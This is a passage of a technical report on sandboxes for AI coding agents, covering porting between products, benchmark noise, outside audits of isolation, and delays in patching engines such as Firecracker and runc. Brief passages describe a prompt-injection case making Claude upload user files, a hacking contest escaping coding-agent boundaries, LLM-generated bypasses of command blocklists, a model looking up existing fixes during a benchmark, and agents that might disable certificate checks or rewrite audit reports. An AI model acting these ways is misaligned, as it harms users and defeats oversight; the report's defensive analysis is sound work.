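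Sharing the project folder with the sandbox is the easiest step to get wrong. Docker puts the folder at the same path inside the sandbox as on the Mac, while users of the other three choose a path, so a script that contains the old path may fail. Shuru also keeps the agent's changes in a temporary layer unless the developer adds both `:rw` and `--allow-host-writes`. Prasakis's short example leaves both out, so a developer who copied it could see the agent fix a bug and pass the tests, then find the project unchanged.

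Docker can open a port on an existing sandbox. The other three need the port number before the sandbox starts, so if the agent starts a second server halfway through a task, someone has to restart the sandbox.

The credential options have similar names but protect the key differently. Docker, microsandbox and Shuru keep it on the host. Shuru and Deno's sandbox give the agent a placeholder instead of the key. SmolVM's `--secret-env` puts the real key in the program's environment, where hostile code could read it. SmolVM's documentation describes this risk and, for SSH keys, recommends a different method that keeps them on the host.

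### Rewriting, rebuilding and re-checking

To move an agent between sandboxes, the developer has to rewrite the calls to the sandbox, rebuild the environment the agent works in, and check again what the agent can reach.

An adapter translates a general request, such as "run this command", into each product's own syntax, so developers mostly don't have to change their application when they switch sandboxes. But it cannot add a feature that the product lacks. For instance, ComputeSDK's adapter for microsandbox can open ports and save disks only when the sandbox runs on the user's own machine.

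The adapter's maintainers also have to keep up with changes. Crabbox, which runs commands in several kinds of sandbox, lists eight Docker commands that its adapter depends on and warns users whose version of Docker's tool differs from the one its maintainers tested. An upgrade to its SmolVM adapter required some users to replace their access keys because the old ones did not permit file transfers.

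How hard an environment is to rebuild depends on how the developer made it. If the developer used a standard container image, microsandbox and SmolVM can both start from it. TanStack AI's shared interface also lets a developer list the repository and setup commands once and reuse them with any provider. An environment that someone has adjusted by hand for weeks is harder to move, because there may be no full list of what is in it.

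Developers can lose logins and history even when they stay with the same vendor. In a thread on Docker's forum, *Where default and current proxy settings are located in new sbx system?*, a user expected to have to recreate every sandbox when moving from Docker's older sandbox command to `sbx`. The user would lose the agents' conversation history and the Claude Code login, which was "not a big deal on one machine" but could cause friction across an organisation.

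Re-checking security takes the most knowledge of the particular product, as Varlock's *smolvm* illustrates. Varlock makes a proxy that runs on the host and inserts real keys into the agent's requests. In SmolVM 1.7.1, an agent with ordinary network access could use the proxy, but could also bypass it and contact any site. Limiting the agent to approved addresses prevented this, but also switched SmolVM to a different networking system, from which the agent could not reach the proxy. Users therefore had to choose between hiding the keys and restricting the network.

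SmolVM's developers merged a fix on 30 July 2026 that makes the combined setup possible. That setup also lets the agent contact other services on the host, such as a local database. A developer could easily miss this, since the agent works normally in all of these setups.

### Ports that succeed but weaken protection

OpenSandbox accepts the same calls whichever backend the operator has chosen. By default, according to Prasakis, it runs containers that share the host's kernel. If a company moves an agent from an OpenSandbox server that uses microVMs to one with the default settings, the agent still clones the same repository, runs the same tests and gets the same results. But a flaw in the kernel running the agent's code could now let hostile code take over the host, whereas before the move it would have put only the virtual machine at risk.

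The agent does not have to change when the runtime does, which the Agentic AI Foundation presents as an advantage. It is one, but it also means that the company cannot tell from a successful run how well the new sandbox isolates the agent.

Sometimes the connecting code causes the weakness. Docker's sandbox decrypts web traffic to enforce its network rules, so programs inside it receive Docker's certificate instead of the website's and may refuse to connect. Rivet's *We Reverse-Engineered Docker Sandbox's Undocumented MicroVM API* (2026) got an integration working by turning off certificate checks. Rivet advises installing Docker's certificate instead in production, but a developer who copied the example would have a working agent that accepted any certificate.

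An integration can also reverse a safe default. SmolVM blocks a machine's outside network access until the user asks for it. Nextflow, a tool for running scientific workflows, turns that access on by default when it uses SmolVM, according to Seqera's *smolvm*. Nextflow is not an AI agent, but an agent harness could make the same choice.

Even one company's command can have different effects depending on where the sandbox runs. On a laptop, `sbx ports` makes the agent's test server available only to that machine unless the user specifies another address. With the `--cloud` option, it returns a public web address, according to Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes*. A test server that was safe without a password on the laptop may then be open to strangers.

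Saving the environment can expose credentials too. Tessl's *creating sbx templates* warns that a saved Docker template includes any secret added by hand to the sandbox's files. A team that shared the template to make a move easier would also share the secret.

Ordinary tests miss these problems because they only check that permitted actions work. A better test also tries actions that should fail, such as contacting a forbidden site or writing outside the project folder. Varlock's instructions include a simple test, printing the key from inside the sandbox to confirm that only a placeholder appears.

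### How the sandbox affects benchmark scores

Moving an agent can also change how capable it appears. Coding benchmarks have an agent work on tasks in a sandbox and then test the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in early 2026, measured the effect of the sandbox's resource limits. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each container the resources the benchmark recommends and killed it if it used more.

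| Resource limit | Infrastructure error rate | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| as recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| three times as much | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within random variation |
| no limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Scores barely changed because most of the agents that crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond that point, extra memory let agents solve tasks in ways that had been impossible. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and succeed, so the limit partly determines which model looks better.

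Anthropic discovered the problem when its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Both used the same recommended resources, but the leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers briefly exceed those amounts, while Anthropic's cluster immediately killed any container that did. So a developer can copy every number into a new sandbox's settings and still give the agent a different test.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source projects. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard gaps under 3 points with scepticism unless the settings are known to match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. Its maintainers now consider any change to the agent's resources a reason to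 rerun every trial.

Access to information can affect scores much more than memory. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, tested two models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. When it hid the repositories' Git history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two models grew from 12.4 points to 19.

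Cursor also found that Opus had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55% of all tasks. Opus's score fell by only 14 points when Cursor changed the Git history and the network rules, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Cursor made both changes together, so its figures do not separate their effects.

The evidence on harnesses is less clear. Snorkel AI lists three harnesses that ran GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench and scored 84.7%, 83.1% and 82.2%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the differences could be due to chance. All three are among the ten best entries on the leaderboard, and scores could differ more with weaker harnesses. The research group Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and harness because the choice of harness can affect performance. Some harnesses also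 adjust how much reasoning the model does, in ways that an evaluator cannot correct.

An agent's benchmark score can vary between runs even when neither the agent nor its sandbox changes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run was chosen, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A company that tests its agent once before a move and once after it could easily see a 2-point change by chance. Averaging ten runs before the move and ten after would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points.

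These experiments show that a score reflects the model, harness and sandbox settings together. They do not show how much a typical move between sandbox products would change a score, because none of them made such a move while keeping everything else the same. Models should therefore be compared in the same sandbox, and sandboxes with the same model and harness. Published scores should include the resource limits, how the sandbox enforces them, the time limit and the network rules.

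### Whether coding agents make porting cheap

A coding agent can now rewrite the connecting code, so for that part of a move, a shared interface mostly isn't worth the trouble. Translating the commands in the table is routine work with good documentation, and some of that documentation is now meant for agents. SmolVM's help text is labelled an "Agent Reference", and Shuru comes with instructions that Claude Code and other agents can install.

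Agents can also reduce the work of rebuilding. They can write installation scripts, run the project's tests and add whatever is missing, because a missing package usually causes a visible error. They cannot always recover a lost conversation history, though, and a person may still have to approve each login.

Using an agent to make the move saves the least work on re-checking security. The agent can write tests that try to reach forbidden sites or read hidden keys, but somebody still has to decide what the sandbox should forbid and confirm which isolation the backend really uses. An agent told only to make the application work may also create new problems. For example, it could clear an error by turning off certificate checks or opening the whole network, and the project's tests would then pass.

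The low cost of writing code weakens the argument that 200 integrations are too expensive, but each one can still contain a mistake of this kind. With a shared interface, security reviewers would examine 30 pieces of connecting code, although they would still need to test the settings of each sandbox a company uses.

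## How far outsiders can audit so many sandboxes

A company that changes sandboxes can test its own settings, but few companies can check a product's isolation themselves. They rely on outside researchers, consultants or the vendor's word. To judge whether a sandbox is safe for a particular job, an outside auditor needs five facts:

- the boundary, including which kernel the agent's code runs on
- the default policy, meaning what the agent can reach if the user changes nothing
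- the credentials that the agent can read or use
- the logs, including what they leave out and whether the agent could alter them
- the versions of the product and engine that are actually running

Documentation can be wrong about something as basic as whether a sandbox has its own kernel. According to the README for Daytona's open-source version, each sandbox has "a dedicated kernel". When Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed that version with its default settings, the kernel visible from inside the sandbox was the host's. Daytona offers stronger isolation on request, so the README may describe a different setup from the one most people who install it will get.

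Even accurate logs can fail to reveal an attack. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell records the destination, port and program for every outgoing connection, and whether the policy allowed it. Those entries would show that an agent contacted an approved site, but not what it sent there. In the Claude Cowork case, where a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's files to Anthropic's own servers, a log like this would have shown only a permitted connection.

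### Five products on one machine

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study shows how much two outsiders can establish. They tested five products, each with a different engine, on one rented Linux server with no virtual machine beneath it. Every sandbox used its product's default settings. They compared six things: how much of the kernel the agent's code could reach, what host information was exposed to it, how much extra hardening an operator could add, the engine's published vulnerabilities, how quickly fixes arrived, and how heavily the engine is fuzzed.

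The measurements of exposure and leaked information came from running probes in the sandboxes and inspecting the isolation software from the host. The results on vulnerabilities, fixes and fuzzing came from public code, security notices and release records. The hardening results used both methods.

The study assumes that a single operator runs hostile code on its own machines, so its results are useful to someone installing E2B or Daytona. It doesn't cover the main threat to a hosted service, which is one customer's code attacking another's. It also excludes attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes and leaks through the processor's timing.

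Andronchik and Lokhmakov assess whether each product resists escape, hides information about the host, accepts extra hardening and receives fixes promptly. They give no overall ranking because operators care about different things. No product met all four standards without reservations. The table shows selected results.

| Product | Engine | Risky kernel features within reach (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28 checks) | Hardening layers on by default (of 7) | Layers an operator cannot add | Public fuzzing |
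|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | continuous |
| E2B | Firecracker | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | none |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Daytona | runc | 11 | 10 | 1 | 5 | narrow |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | tests exist but do not run automatically |

The 14 kernel features are functions and devices that past attacks have used. Reaching one does not mean an attack would work. The counts are also hard to compare across types of isolation, because a feature that code reaches in a microVM may belong to the virtual machine's own kernel, while in Daytona's container it belongs to the host's. Daytona and microsandbox both score 11, but Daytona probably puts the host in more danger.

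Another measure of exposure is the filter that limits which requests the isolation software can make to the host's kernel if hostile code takes it over. Firecracker's filter allows 55 kinds of request and gVisor's allows 84. microsandbox and Daytona had no filter. Arrakis had one on 32 of its 33 threads, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded it as missing in earlier runs because the main thread was unfiltered. They found the filter when they checked each thread separately.

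A small exposed surface limits the code an attacker can reach, but that code can still contain flaws. Firecracker has the strictest filter of the five, yet both of its recently published flaws could help code escape the sandbox.

The leaked details include the host's processor model, total memory and disk serial numbers. They help an attacker recognise a machine but do not let code escape the sandbox. The result of one of Daytona's disk checks varied between runs depending on what earlier sandboxes had left behind, so the count of ten could have been nine in another run.

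### What the type of isolation does not reveal

A buyer who knows only that a sandbox uses a microVM knows little about its defaults. E2B, microsandbox and Arrakis all use microVMs, but code in Arrakis can reach 12 of the 14 risky kernel features, while code in E2B can reach only seven. Arrakis also lets code inside the sandbox start its own virtual machines, which exposes more of the software that an attacker might exploit. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not tell whether Arrakis's developers intended this.

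Daytona is the clearest case of a product weakening its engine. The study checked seven standard Linux protections that an operator might add around a sandbox, such as filters on kernel requests, limits on the number of processes, and rules that stop a program from gaining new privileges. Five of them were unavailable in Daytona. Four were blocked because it always starts containers in Docker's "privileged" mode, which removes many of the usual restrictions. The fifth, the process limit, was missing because Daytona gave operators no way to set it.

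An operator could not restore any of the five missing protections without changing Daytona's source code. Of the other two, the test machine did not support SELinux, and Daytona applied the second only to the process that starts the container. The privileged mode could undo that protection for the agent's own code. The engine, runc, works with all seven protections, so an auditor who examined only runc would have missed the problem.

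Where the study reports that an operator could add a hardening layer, Andronchik and Lokhmakov usually inferred this from the source code and did not test whether the sandbox still worked with it. They expect some combinations to fail, particularly for microVMs, which need privileges that one of the layers removes. The zeros in the table therefore mean only that an operator can try adding layers to the product.

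microsandbox shows how an absence of bad news can mislead. Its engine, libkrun, had no published CVEs, probably because few people have looked for flaws in it. It also had no public fuzzing, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of its security. When they searched its code for the word "fuzz", the five matches were all in the names of display settings. They therefore treat the engine's remaining flaws as unmeasured.

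Fuzzing gives outsiders some evidence about flaws that nobody has reported yet. gVisor has the best public fuzzing record, with a fuzzer that runs continuously and results that anyone can see on a website. runc has two fuzzing tests, which cover a narrow part of its code. Firecracker has no public fuzzer, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov corrected their initial assumption that it did. Amazon probably tests Firecracker privately, but outsiders can't see how much.

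Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18 fuzzing tests, but their automated system only checks that the tests compile. One test covers a component that contained a serious flaw, published in May 2026, which a security researcher from the Qubes OS project found by hand. Running that test regularly might have found the flaw sooner.

### What outsiders cannot see

Even the most skilled outside auditor cannot learn some of the five facts. E2B's self-hosted software installs a version of Firecracker that anyone can look up, but customers of E2B's hosted service cannot find out which version they are using. Unless E2B tells them, they don't know whether a published flaw affects them.

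Public databases have gaps too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov started with OSV, a widely used database of flaws in open-source software. Their searches returned nothing for four of the five engines, although three of those four (Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and gVisor) had published flaws listed elsewhere. Two official sources also rated the severity of one Cloud Hypervisor flaw differently, at 7.2 and 9.1 out of 10, because only one of them classified it as exploitable over a network.

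Outsiders can also lose access. On 11 June 2026, less than three weeks after the date on Andronchik and Lokhmakov's paper, Daytona (2026) announced that it was closing its production code, giving security as the only reason. AI can now search public code for flaws faster than any human team, and Daytona cites an AI system that found all twelve previously unknown flaws fixed in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Daytona argued that publishing the design of the boundary had become too risky for a company whose product exists to contain hostile code.

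The threat is real, but closing the code makes it harder for customers to check Daytona's security. Andronchik and Lokhmakov identified the privileged setting from a line in Daytona's public source code. If Daytona has changed the setting since, outsiders can no longer confirm that by reading the code. The old repository is still public but no longer updated, so attackers can study any of its code that the private version still uses. Daytona has promised to keep publishing how its isolation works and to use AI to look for its own flaws. Customers will have to trust the results, whereas with open code they could run the same AI tools themselves.

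One person can sometimes learn a lot quickly when the code is open. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, reported that Codex used Seatbelt on Macs and both Landlock and seccomp on Linux. OpenAI's documentation now names bubblewrap for Linux, so part of that analysis may have gone out of date within a year.

Researchers can also attack a product without reading its code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents. Contestants had to cross a security boundary while the agent was doing ordinary work, and the rules excluded jailbreaks and the agents' unsafe modes. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and one flaw in Codex earned $40,000. The vendors already knew about several of the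 flaws they used. A contest like this proves that flaws exist, but it can't show how many remain, and this one covered only three of the best-known agents.

### Attempts at a common measure

Published research offers little help in comparing products. Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the security of agents' execution into 17 categories and found that researchers almost never test isolation and access-control designs against each other on a shared benchmark. ShellSieve collected 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, used a language model to generate ways around them, and tried each one in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the method. None of the isolation papers Rashidi reviewed repeated its own tests under attacks of this kind.

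The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy is the broadest attempt to put products on one scale. It scores seven layers of defence, from the isolation engine to the logs, and separately scores how finely a user can control each one. The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, instructs an AI agent to read source code first and to treat blog posts as claims that need support. A score based only on documents or code is "preliminary", and it becomes "verified" when somebody tests the sandbox.

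The guide has sensible rules against inflated scores. It gives no points for planned features or general security certificates, and at most 1 out of 4 for any protection that the agent's code can bypass. But the published score reflects what a product can do when the user configures it well. If a network filter is off by default, the product still gets credit for it, with a note about the default. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested the defaults, so the same product could look strong in the taxonomy and weak in their study even if both are correct.

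The taxonomy also lets users score a combination of products by taking the higher score at each layer, which assumes that the protections work together. For a time, users of SmolVM and the Varlock proxy had to choose between hiding their keys and restricting the network, even though the combination would have received full credit for both.

Test programs can replace some of this judgement. The taxonomy's tool, ast-probe, runs inside a sandbox, tests each of the seven layers and produces a score. The security consultancy ControlPlane has a similar tool, sandbox-probe, which lists what code inside a sandbox can reach. A company could run either after every update to see whether anything had changed.

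Both tools have limits. ast-probe can wrongly report no isolation when it runs inside a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel. It cannot detect logs that the operator keeps outside the sandbox, or assess how a sandbox protects credentials if there are none to find. ControlPlane warns that its tool does not guard against an agent that rewrites the report before the user sees it. Neither tool can prove that a boundary has no unknown flaws.

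*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), published in June by researchers at Fujitsu, presents a framework that covers any controlled environment for testing an AI system, including driving simulators and robot test stands. The framework has fifteen dimensions of evidence and a weakest-link rule, under which a claim is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. In one example, a robot test has a complete record of the forces involved but no calibration file, so it cannot support a claim that the robot's contact was safe.

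The rule would be strict for a hosted sandbox. The claim that hostile code cannot reach the host depends on the boundary, its settings and the engine version. If the vendor won't disclose the version, even excellent logs cannot make up for it. The rule suits a company checking a specific claim better than one comparing forty products, and reviewers could still disagree about which evidence a claim needs.

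Recording the isolation boundary with every run would be a simpler improvement. TanStack's *Providers* lists the isolation each option in its shared interface provides, from "none (host)" for a local process to a container for Docker. If an application saved the provider's name with each result, an auditor could later see which runs had no isolation. The record would also have to include the provider's settings and engine version, because the name alone would not reveal a change like Daytona's privileged mode.

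Sometimes an audit record would only repeat a vendor's promise. LatticeFlow's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)* checks from outside whether an agent with full control inside Anthropic's sandbox is still confined. For sandboxes in Anthropic's cloud, the result relies on Anthropic's guarantee. For self-hosted ones, the check returns an error because LatticeFlow cannot verify the isolation from outside. The error is more informative, because the customer learns from it that somebody still has to verify the isolation.

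| Measurement | Who scores | Whether others can repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Andronchik and Lokhmakov | two outside researchers | yes for the probes, with published code; public records may have changed |
| *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* | its creator and volunteers, who may work for vendors | partly; scorers must give reasons, and anyone can run ast-probe |
| ControlPlane | whoever runs the tool | yes, for what code inside the sandbox can reach |
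| Prasakis | the developer of one of the products | yes, but the tests cover convenience rather than security |
| LatticeFlow | LatticeFlow, relying on Anthropic | no independent test of the cloud boundary |

People with a stake in the outcome can still produce useful scores if the rules leave little room for opinion. Prasakis used pass-or-fail tests because rating how easy each task felt would have made every result depend on personal judgement. Andronchik and Lokhmakov went further and required two runs within an hour to give identical verdicts, marking unstable checks as inconclusive.

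### How the work grows

Suppose that a full audit takes ten days, of which six go on the engine and four on the product's own code and settings. Auditing 40 products separately would take 400 days. If the products share eight engines and auditors examine each engine only once, the total falls to 208 days. The saving depends on how much of the work concerns the engine:

| Days on the engine | Days on the product | 40 separate audits | With eight shared engine audits |
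|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 400 days | 208 days |
| 2 | 8 | 400 days | 336 days |

These durations are assumptions, but the second row may be closer to what users need because most known failures have been in policies and connecting code.

Keeping the audits current would take longer than doing them once. If each product had one release a month, and checking a release took one day for each of three common configurations, 40 products would need 1,440 days of work a year, which is more than six people working full time. One release a month is probably a low estimate for a young product. Docker launched the microVM version of its sandbox in January, and Docker (2026) lists version 0.53.0 on 11 November. That release changed how the sandbox handles credentials and made it open some local ports automatically, and an auditor would want to check both changes.

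Three configurations is also a small sample. Ten independent on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations, so auditors have to choose the defaults and a few common alternatives to test. Automated probes can cover many more, and ShellSieve's tests of 1,709 command lists suggest that AI can do much of the searching for weak policies. People would still have to decide what each sandbox should forbid.

Shared engines also attract scrutiny that a small project is unlikely to get. Researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University built a fuzzer specifically for gVisor that reached some chosen parts of gVisor's code up to 131 times faster than the standard tool. Every product that uses gVisor can benefit from what they find. The builder of a new engine has to attract that scrutiny from scratch, as libkrun's record shows.

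An audit of a sandbox engine can be reused for a product only if the product leaves the engine's protections in place and runs a version the auditors examined. Daytona's privileged mode does not leave those protections in place. Customers of E2B's hosted service cannot check whether it runs an audited version of Firecracker, so they could not tell whether even a thorough public audit applied to them.

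## How long a security fix takes to reach users

An audited sandbox can become unsafe overnight if somebody finds a new flaw in its engine. A fix has to pass from the engine's developers ("upstream") to the products that use their code ("downstream"), and then to the user's own sandboxes, before it protects anyone.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how long engine developers took to release security fixes and how long the five products they tested took to adopt them. The developers had nearly always released a fix by the day a flaw became public. As of 21 May 2026, some products had every published fix, while arrakis lacked fixes for two serious flaws, one of them for 90 days.

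### The route from engine to running sandbox

A Firecracker flaw from 2026 illustrates the steps. Code with full control of a virtual machine could write outside the memory it should have been able to reach. That could crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, might let the code run on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced the flaw on 7 April, thanked Anthropic for reporting it, and told users to install version 1.14.4 or 1.15.1. From there, the fix still has some way to go:

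1. Each product's developers change their pin, the engine version that the product installs until someone chooses another.
2. A hosted provider puts the new engine on its servers. People who run the product on their own machines have to install the product's update themselves.
3. Sandboxes that started on the old engine stop, and new ones start on the fixed version.

Changing the pin takes more work if the product uses a fork, which is its own modified copy of the engine. Its developers have to add the fix to the fork and rebuild it, as AWS reminds them. E2B has a fork of Firecracker. In February, *Move memfile dirty tracking to Firecracker* (ValentaTomas, 2026) proposed changing how E2B tracks a sandbox's memory. The proposal depended on a change to the fork, and E2B would also have had to stop using Firecracker 1.12 and 1.10 or adapt the change to both. Developers have to patch every engine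 version that their product still uses.

Developers have good reasons to pin an engine version, since an update can break their product and they know that the version they tested works. According to Firecracker's *Releases*, versions 1.12, 1.13 and 1.15 each included a change that required users to make new snapshots, the saved copies of running virtual machines. A provider whose customers leave sandboxes paused for weeks may well want to postpone such an update.

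The last step matters most for long-running sandboxes. Half of DeepSeek's training containers last less than 18 minutes, so new ones soon replace them. A developer's sandbox may stay open for days and keeps using the old engine until it restarts. A snapshot also contains the virtual machine's kernel, so restoring an old snapshot brings back the old kernel and its flaws.

When the flaw is in the host's kernel, a container operator needs a fix from the Linux distribution, and a new version of the sandbox product would not help. On 30 April 2026 E2B announced in *Insights* that a kernel flaw known as Copy Fail did not affect its sandboxes, and used the announcement to criticise containers. E2B sells microVMs, so it benefits from the comparison, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov also find that the flaw affects containers more directly.

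### When the public learns of a flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the developers announce it when they have a fix. In the notes for version 1.14.4, Firecracker listed the fix for the April flaw as "#XXXX", while other changes have reference numbers that readers can use to look up the discussion.

runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor all work this way. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked at 24 published flaws in the three engines, including some from before their two-year window. By their count, 23 had a fix on the day of disclosure. The exception was a runc flaw from 2023, which took 26 days.

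The zeros are weak evidence of how fast the developers work, because they time the announcement to match the fix. A flaw that took a year to fix in private and one that took a week would both count as zero days. The dates are also approximate. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a Firecracker flaw on 23 January, but the release that fixed it had come out three days earlier.

gVisor's developers usually fix a flaw first and publish a CVE much later. For the four gVisor flaws published since 2023, users could install the fix between five and fifteen months before the announcement:

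| gVisor flaw | Fixed release | CVE published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak random numbers in networking (CVE-2024-10026) | 30 October 2023 | 30 January 2025 | 458 |
| Predictable port numbers (CVE-2024-10603) | 12 November 2023 | 30 January 2025 | 445 |
| Error in tracking mounted folders (CVE-2023-7258) | 2 December 2023 | 15 May 2024 | 165 |
| Mishandled file privileges (CVE-2025-2713) | 23 March 2024 | 28 March 2025 | 370 |

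Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider this "operationally a strict improvement" on coordinated disclosure. That is true for people who install every gVisor release, since they were safe before the public knew of any danger, but not for a product that stays on one version. Developers who pinned gVisor in September 2023 would have had no public warning about the weak random numbers until 458 days after the fix. Meanwhile, anyone studying gVisor's public code changes could have worked out what was wrong with the older version.

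Early fixes may also be incomplete. In April 2026 gVisor's developers extended the random-number fix to five more places in the code.

In a third pattern, a researcher publishes a flaw before the developers have a fix, and the delay measures how quickly they respond. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no such case among the sandbox engines, so we can learn little from their results about how an engine's developers would handle one.

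### arrakis and its two missing fixes

arrakis chose Cloud Hypervisor version 44.0 on 4 February 2025 and still used it on 21 May 2026, 471 days later. Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer releases in that time, or about one every 39 days. The version number is in a single line of arrakis's installation script, and the project had no automatic process for changing it.

Four of the newer releases contained serious security fixes:

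| Date | Event | Age of the pin | Time without the fix by 21 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | arrakis chooses version 44.0 | 0 days | – |
| 20 February 2026 | versions 50.1 and 51.0 fix a leak of host data | 381 days | 471 − 381 = 90 days |
| 14 May 2026 | versions 51.2 and 52.0 fix a possible escape to the host | 464 days | 471 − 464 = 7 days |

The 471 days are the age of the pin, so they overstate how long arrakis's users went without an available fix. Cloud Hypervisor published no security fixes in the first 381 of those days. The 90 and 7 days are minimums, because both fixes were still missing when Andronchik and Lokhmakov stopped counting. They read arrakis's code in May, and the project may have updated since.

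An old pin also makes the next update harder. Getting the February fix would require moving arrakis from version 44 to at least version 50, and getting both fixes would require version 51.2 or later. An operator can change the line in the script without waiting for arrakis's developers, but would then have to check that the rest of the product works with an engine at least seven major versions newer.

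### E2B's default engine

On 21 May 2026, E2B's self-hosted software had used the same default build of Firecracker 1.14.1 for at most 121 days, because Firecracker released that version on 20 January 2026. Andronchik and Lokhmakov incorrectly report that the software had used this build since 17 April 2025, which would make it 399 days. That date is also earlier than E2B's *fc-versions* (2025), the repository for its engine builds, which dates only from 7 December 2025.

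On 21 May, 44 days after Firecracker released the April fix, E2B's default build still did not have it. E2B needed a much smaller update than arrakis did, because Firecracker had also fixed the 1.14 series. E2B only had to go from 1.14.1 to 1.14.4, though it also had to rebuild its fork.

E2B's developers made two new builds of the engine in May. The 18 May build repaired a fault in saving and restoring virtual machines, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no sign of the April security fix in either build.

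They were also unsure whether E2B's default included the fix for the flaw disclosed in January, because E2B modifies the engine. It probably did. The flaw was in the jailer, a program that confines Firecracker on the host, and Firecracker's release notes for version 1.14.1 list only one change, which is to the jailer. A build based on 1.14.1 should have the fix unless E2B removed it.

E2B's users may not have been in danger even without the fix. According to AWS, the April flaw affects Firecracker only when the operator turns on PCI, an optional way of connecting virtual devices. Using the flaw to run code on the host also requires another condition, such as a custom kernel or a particular snapshot setup. It is unclear whether E2B's default settings meet these conditions. Operators who use PCI can avoid the flaw without an update by turning PCI off, though this may slow disks and networking.

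E2B's release process partly explains why self-hosted users wait. Under the instructions in E2B's *fc-versions*, developers should try a new engine on some users first, then give it to everyone, and change the default in the public code only once the engine has proved stable. This is a sensible way to catch faults, but people who host E2B themselves get the new engine last.

It also means that E2B's own cloud service could have had the April fix well before 21 May, though its customers cannot check.

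Later public notes don't show whether the default has changed. E2B's *Changelog* (2026) mentions "dependency and base image CVE patches" in all four of its updates from 14 July to 3 August, but does not name a Firecracker version. A security team could not use those notes to confirm that the April flaw had been patched.

### Why the installation route matters

Daytona relies on the copy of runc that comes with Docker, which its standard instructions tell users to install. Docker 29.0.0 already had the fixes for the three serious runc flaws that became public in November 2025. By 20 May 2026, Docker had moved to a newer version of runc, and anyone who followed Daytona's instructions with an up-to-date Docker had every runc fix from the previous two years.

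Users who installed runc from Ubuntu 24.04's ordinary packages did not get fixes for the November flaws. Distributions often keep an older version of a program and adapt security fixes to it, which is called backporting. Ubuntu's maintainers marked the ordinary runc package "Ignored" for these flaws and gave the reason "backport too intrusive". They did fix them in Ubuntu's snap package, which bundles a program with the other software it needs. A more limited runc flaw, public since 2024, still had no fix in either package after more than 625 days.

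In an earlier version of their analysis, Andronchik and Lokhmakov wrongly assumed that Daytona used Ubuntu's ordinary package, and recorded that its users would never get the November fixes. They corrected the result after reading Daytona's installation instructions. A company checking its own sandbox could make the same mistake, so it should look at the runc program that is actually running.

The table compares the products on 21 May 2026.

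| Product | Isolation | How a new engine arrives | Published engine fixes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | userspace kernel | frequent releases of gVisor itself | none |
| Daytona, standard installation | container | with Docker's updates | none |
| microsandbox | microVM | a new pin every one to three months | none, as its engine had no published flaws |
| E2B, self-hosted | microVM | developers change the default after testing | one, for at least 44 days |
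| E2B, hosted | microVM | E2B updates its servers | unknown |
| arrakis | microVM | someone edits the installation script | two, for at least 90 and 7 days |

gVisor's good result comes partly from how the study defines a product. gVisor is both the engine and the product there, so nobody downstream could cause a delay. Modal and other services that build on gVisor may have pins of their own, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not measure those.

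Daytona's containers are the weakest type of isolation in the table, but they had a better patch record than two of the three microVM products. That record doesn't make Daytona safer, because its users needed the fixes more (runc had four escape-type flaws in two years) and its privileged mode still removed most of the usual protections. A buyer who picks a microVM for its stronger boundary should also ask how old the engine is.

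### Products that nobody updates

When a product's developers leave, its pinned dependency version stops changing. VibeBox's public commits span only 11 days in February 2026. It is one of just four sandboxes that Prasakis found to be open-source, local, based on microVMs and made for coding agents on a Mac.

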